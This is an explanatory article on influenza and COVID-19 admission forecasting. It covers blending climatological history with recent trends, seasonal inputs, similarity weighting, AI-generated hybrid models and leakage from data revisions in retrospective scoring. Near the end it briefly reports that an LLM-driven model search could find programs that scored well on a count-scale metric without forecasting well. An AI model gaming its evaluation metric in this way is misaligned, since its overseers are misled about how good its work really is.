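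Suppose the example state's last four counts are 160, 240, 320 and 400. The line reaches 640 by week 4, and its 90% range might run from 380 to 900. The climatological forecast has a median of 250 and a range of 40 to 620. If history has a weight of 0.4 at the median and 0.8 at both ends of the range, the blend has a median of 484 (0.4 × 250 + 0.6 × 640) and a range of 108 to 676.

The blended range extends 376 below the median but only 192 above it, because history lowers the upper end. A larger disagreement between history and the trend would put the quantiles in the wrong order. If the trend forecast were 1,500 with a 0.95 quantile of 1,700, the same weights would give a median of 1,000 and a 0.95 quantile of 836. Sorting the quantiles would make the forecast valid, but its upper tail would still be too short. With weights of this kind, history lowers the upper quantiles most in seasons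 that exceed all previous ones.

The trend also depends on how the forecaster fits the line. A least-squares line through weekly values of 50, 100, 200 and 400 is at 360 in the latest week, below the observed 400, so it starts too low when growth is accelerating. In a later reconstruction of its submissions, Delphi started the line at the most recent value.

### How the blend performed in 2024–25

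Shemetov and Weber write that climate_linear did "surprisingly well given its simplicity" for influenza in 2024–25. It kept pace with other models while admissions were rising but fell behind afterwards. This was probably because the recent trend corrected the climatological level early on, but the historical data later pulled the forecasts too low.

Delphi's influenza submission used only climate_linear for two weeks from November 27, after which the group added more elaborate models. Its COVID-19 submission used only climate_linear for nine weeks. Delphi's influenza forecasts ranked in the top five by WIS, although the leading models' scores were close together. Those forecasts came from a changing mix of methods, so their score doesn't measure how well climate_linear performed by itself.

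The separate score for climate_linear is partly retrospective. Delphi scored its component models using their end-of-season versions, which could include improvements made after the group saw earlier results. The other teams' scores are for forecasts submitted during the season.

### Seasonal values as model inputs

Instead of choosing the weights, a forecaster can let a regression estimate them by giving it the usual value for the target week as an input:

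forecast = a + b × latest count + c × usual value in the target week

If a is 0 and b and c are both 0.5, a latest count of 400 and a usual value of 250 give a forecast of 325. A machine-learning model can use the usual value in more complicated ways, for example by giving it more weight when recent counts are erratic.

Such inputs must match the forecast horizon, according to the documentation in *R/step_climate.R*, Delphi's code for calculating them. To forecast December 15 on December 1, the model needs the usual level for December 15. The training data need the same shift, so that each past date is paired with the usual level for two weeks later.

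With few seasons, this method can make seasonal history look more useful than it is. The code calculates the usual values from all the training data, so each past outcome contributes to the input used to predict it. With four seasons, a quarter of the values in a window come from the outcome's own season. Even if there is no real seasonality, regressing past outcomes on each week's simple average across seasons will give the averages a coefficient of 1, because they include the outcomes' own chance variation. The forecaster can avoid this by calculating each season's input from the other seasons only.

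### Training on the same part of past seasons

Seasonal history can also supply the usual rate of growth instead of the usual level. Delphi's windowed_seasonal model predicts admissions from the two latest weekly values, but it learns the relationship only from data within four weeks of the same point in past seasons.

Suppose admissions typically grow 25% a week in early December and fall 15% a week in early February. If there were 400 admissions this week, a much simplified version of the model that uses only the latest count would forecast 500 for next week in December and 340 in February. A model trained on the whole year would mix periods of growth and decline and might forecast almost no change in either month.

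Such a model can forecast more admissions than any past season had. Three weeks of growth at 25% a week turn 400 admissions into 781, well above the highest count in the example state's record. The model should therefore forecast an unusually severe season better than a climatological baseline does. But its forecasts still depend on the season's timing. If a season peaks late, the model draws on past weeks in which admissions were usually falling, so it could forecast a downturn too early, as most models did in 2024–25.

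Training only on a nine-week window in each of two seasons leaves 18 weeks of data for each state, compared with more than 100 in the full record. Delphi added older influenza data to make up for this. Shemetov and Weber report that the training window greatly improved the basic autoregressive model and that the older data also helped. Using more than two past values made little difference.

Adding emergency department visits improved the model more than adding Google searches for symptoms or wastewater measurements, and the resulting model had a very low WIS for influenza. Delphi also tested an equal mixture of the versions with and without these visits. It expected the mixture to help more for influenza than for COVID-19, because only the influenza versions drew on different information. Averaging helps more when the forecasts' errors are less correlated. For two equally accurate forecasts,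 it lowers the squared error by 25% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.9.

### Giving more weight to similar seasons

Once the current season is under way, a forecaster can give more weight to past seasons that resemble it, as the Columbia group's statistical method did for influenza.

One simple method finds the current season's quantile among past seasons and uses the same quantile to forecast later weeks. In the example state, 400 admissions in week 1 is at about the 0.71 quantile, and that quantile in week 4 is also 400, so the forecast for week 4 is 400. The method assumes that a season keeps its rank, which is often wrong. For example, the season with the highest count in week 1 had only the third-highest in week 4.

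*Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for forecasting influenza-like illness. The method smooths each past season into a curve, then creates many possible versions of the current season. For each version, it picks a past curve at random, moves the peak to a different week, changes the peak's height, and stretches or compresses the curve around the peak by up to 25%. It gives the most weight to the versions that best match the season so far, then adds random noise to the remaining weeks of each curve to produce a full forecast distribution.

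This method can handle an early or late season because it shifts whole curves in time. Altering the curves also produces many more possible curves than the 15 past seasons on record.

The weights can quickly concentrate on a few curves. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and one curve misses each of the last four observations by 0.3 points while another misses each by 0.6. The closer curve then gets about 400 times as much weight, although neither fits badly.

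Brooks and colleagues saw this happen in the 2013–14 season. After a sudden peak around the winter holidays, nearly all the weight went to versions of the 2006–07 season, which had a smaller holiday peak followed by its main peak in early February. The forecasts predicted another peak until late in the season, but none came.

Brooks and colleagues tested the method on 15 past seasons, forecasting each one from the other 14. Their point forecasts of the season's start, peak and length were often at least as accurate as those of the best simpler method. The simpler methods included averaging the other seasons and searching for similar stretches of past data. The test used final figures, so it did not measure the effect of errors in the latest data.

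Weighting outbreaks by similarity can also produce poor forecasts if the forecaster measures similarity badly. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, weighted other outbreaks by their correlation with the current one and compared the resulting forecasts with those of compartmental models adjusted to each week's data. The compartmental models were largely better at predicting when influenza would reach various levels, even though the weighting method could also use outbreaks that came after the one being forecast.

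Weighting past outbreaks by correlation may have contributed to this result. Counts of 10, 20 and 40 are perfectly correlated with counts of 100, 200 and 400, so correlation does not reflect the size of an outbreak. Early in a season, nearly all past outbreaks are rising too, so their weights will be similar and the forecast will be close to a plain average of past seasons. Yang and colleagues also had data on only seven outbreaks, two of which were waves of the 2009 pandemic.

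### Hybrid models written by an AI system

Forecasters manually chose the combinations described so far. Aygün and colleagues had an AI system write and test many combinations of COVID-19 models. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a large language model to write a forecasting program, scores it on past data, and keeps rewriting the more promising versions. It tried about 2,000 programs in each run.

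The system rebuilt eight models from the COVID-19 hub, including CMU-climate_baseline. For each pair of rebuilt models, the language model then described how their methods differed, and the system searched for a hybrid that used the best parts of both. The system selected programs by their WIS on six forecast dates in February and March 2025, and the researchers tested the selected programs on April 5, 12 and 19.

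Eight models can be paired in 28 ways, and the paper's main results cover 26 hybrids. Eleven of them beat both parent models, and ten beat the hub's ensemble. The two most frequent parents of the successful hybrids were CMU-climate_baseline and UMass-ar6_pooled, a statistical model that forecasts from the latest six weeks of data.

The best hybrid paired the climatological baseline with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, a mechanistic model that uses a renewal equation. The hybrid's average WIS was 11.63, 9% lower than the hub ensemble's 12.85.

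Among the other hybrids, one added seasonal history as an input to an autoregressive model, and two gave it to LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Another used LightGBM for the centre of the forecast and past seasons for the spread around it. This split makes sense if current data predict the level well but contain too few extreme outcomes to estimate the tails.

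Aygün and colleagues conclude that the most effective models build on historical averages and recent trends. The results are consistent with this, but the test was small. Its 624 forecasts (three forecast dates, four horizons and 52 places) cover only six different weeks of one epidemic. COVID-19 was also relatively easy to forecast that spring, when the hub ensemble's WIS was less than half its average for the season. In November, Delphi's climatological components had greatly overestimated admissions in several states, so the same hybrid might have done much worse in early winter.

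The best of many hybrids will also tend to look better than it is, because some of its advantage is luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the advantage here, since the winning hybrid had ranked second on the earlier dates used for selection. A more serious problem with the comparison affects all of the AI system's results for that season.

### Leakage from data revisions

Suppose a state first reports 250 admissions for a week and later corrects the figure to 400. A team that submits a forecast at the time has to start from 250, but a researcher who tests a new model after the season may start from 400 without noticing. This is a form of information leakage, in which a model is tested with information that was not available when the forecast was due.

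Aygün and colleagues used the data available on May 1, 2025 for the whole 2024–25 season, which they acknowledge ignores revisions. The hub ensemble they compared their models with used the figures available each week. Their main result was that a separate model, Google Retrospective, had an average WIS 11% lower than the ensemble's over the season. The system chose a new program for this model every few weeks.

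In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed these forecasts and attributed the gain to leakage. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed, then calculated the relative WIS of Google Retrospective against the hub ensemble.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
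| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The ensemble and Google Retrospective were equally accurate where the latest count hardly changed, but Google Retrospective's WIS was 31% lower where the count changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total difference in WIS. In those nine, the ensemble's WIS averaged 189 and Google Retrospective's averaged 88. The December 28 forecasts alone accounted for 28% of the total difference, and holiday figures are especially likely to change.

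Large revisions may also occur in weeks that are hard to forecast for other reasons, so sorting forecasts this way can't fully separate leakage from real skill. Rerunning the programs on the figures as first published would test for leakage more directly. Still, it would be hard to explain why a truly better model had no advantage when the data were reliable.

In Delphi's own experiment, Shemetov and Weber gave one of their influenza models the final figures to find out how much perfect correction of recent data could improve it. That model generally beat every other model by a good margin. They also found very large revisions in a few places, including Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri for both diseases.

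Bracher and Funk did not reanalyse the hybrids, but the same problem applies to them. The hybrid with a WIS of 11.63 used revised data, unlike the ensemble with a WIS of 12.85, so the 9% difference is not reliable evidence that the hybrid would have outperformed the ensemble in real time. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, however, because Google Retrospective had the same advantage on the three April dates and its WIS of 14.39 was 12% higher than the ensemble's.

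Leakage is less likely to explain why hybrids with a climatological parent often succeeded. All the hybrids used the same revised data, and corrections to the latest count barely improve the climatological part of a forecast. The finding that 11 hybrids beat both parents would also be fairly safe if the parents' scores were for the rebuilt models, but the paper is unclear about this. One caption describes the parents as models from the hub competition. If the scores were for the original submissions, the hybrids had better data than their parents.

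Tests on final data tend to overstate how much a forecaster gains by adding current data to a plain climatological baseline, because revisions change the current data but hardly affect the baseline. If the latest count is often incomplete, the forecaster should also give it less weight than a correlation calculated from final data would imply.

### A test in real time

Submitting forecasts before the outcomes are known avoids this problem. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the AI system this way during the 2025–26 season. The system wrote varied models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and the researchers combined them into an ensemble.

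The ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. According to Bracher and Funk, it ranked at the top for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their own analysis of 2024–25, because the method had changed substantially and models' relative performance can vary a lot over time. The earlier system selected a single program at a time, whereas the new one combined several, which gives some protection against relying on a program that did well on past data by chance.

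In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues also found that the choice of score affected what kind of programs the system wrote. Measuring errors on a log scale prevented it from finding programs that scored well without forecasting well. This is plausible, since a program can score well on the count scale while forecasting poorly for small states.

The real-time result is much stronger evidence for the AI system than the retrospective one, but it applies to an ensemble of many kinds of models. To find out how much of the ensemble's accuracy comes from seasonal history, researchers would have to run it with and without its seasonal components, using the data available on each forecast date.
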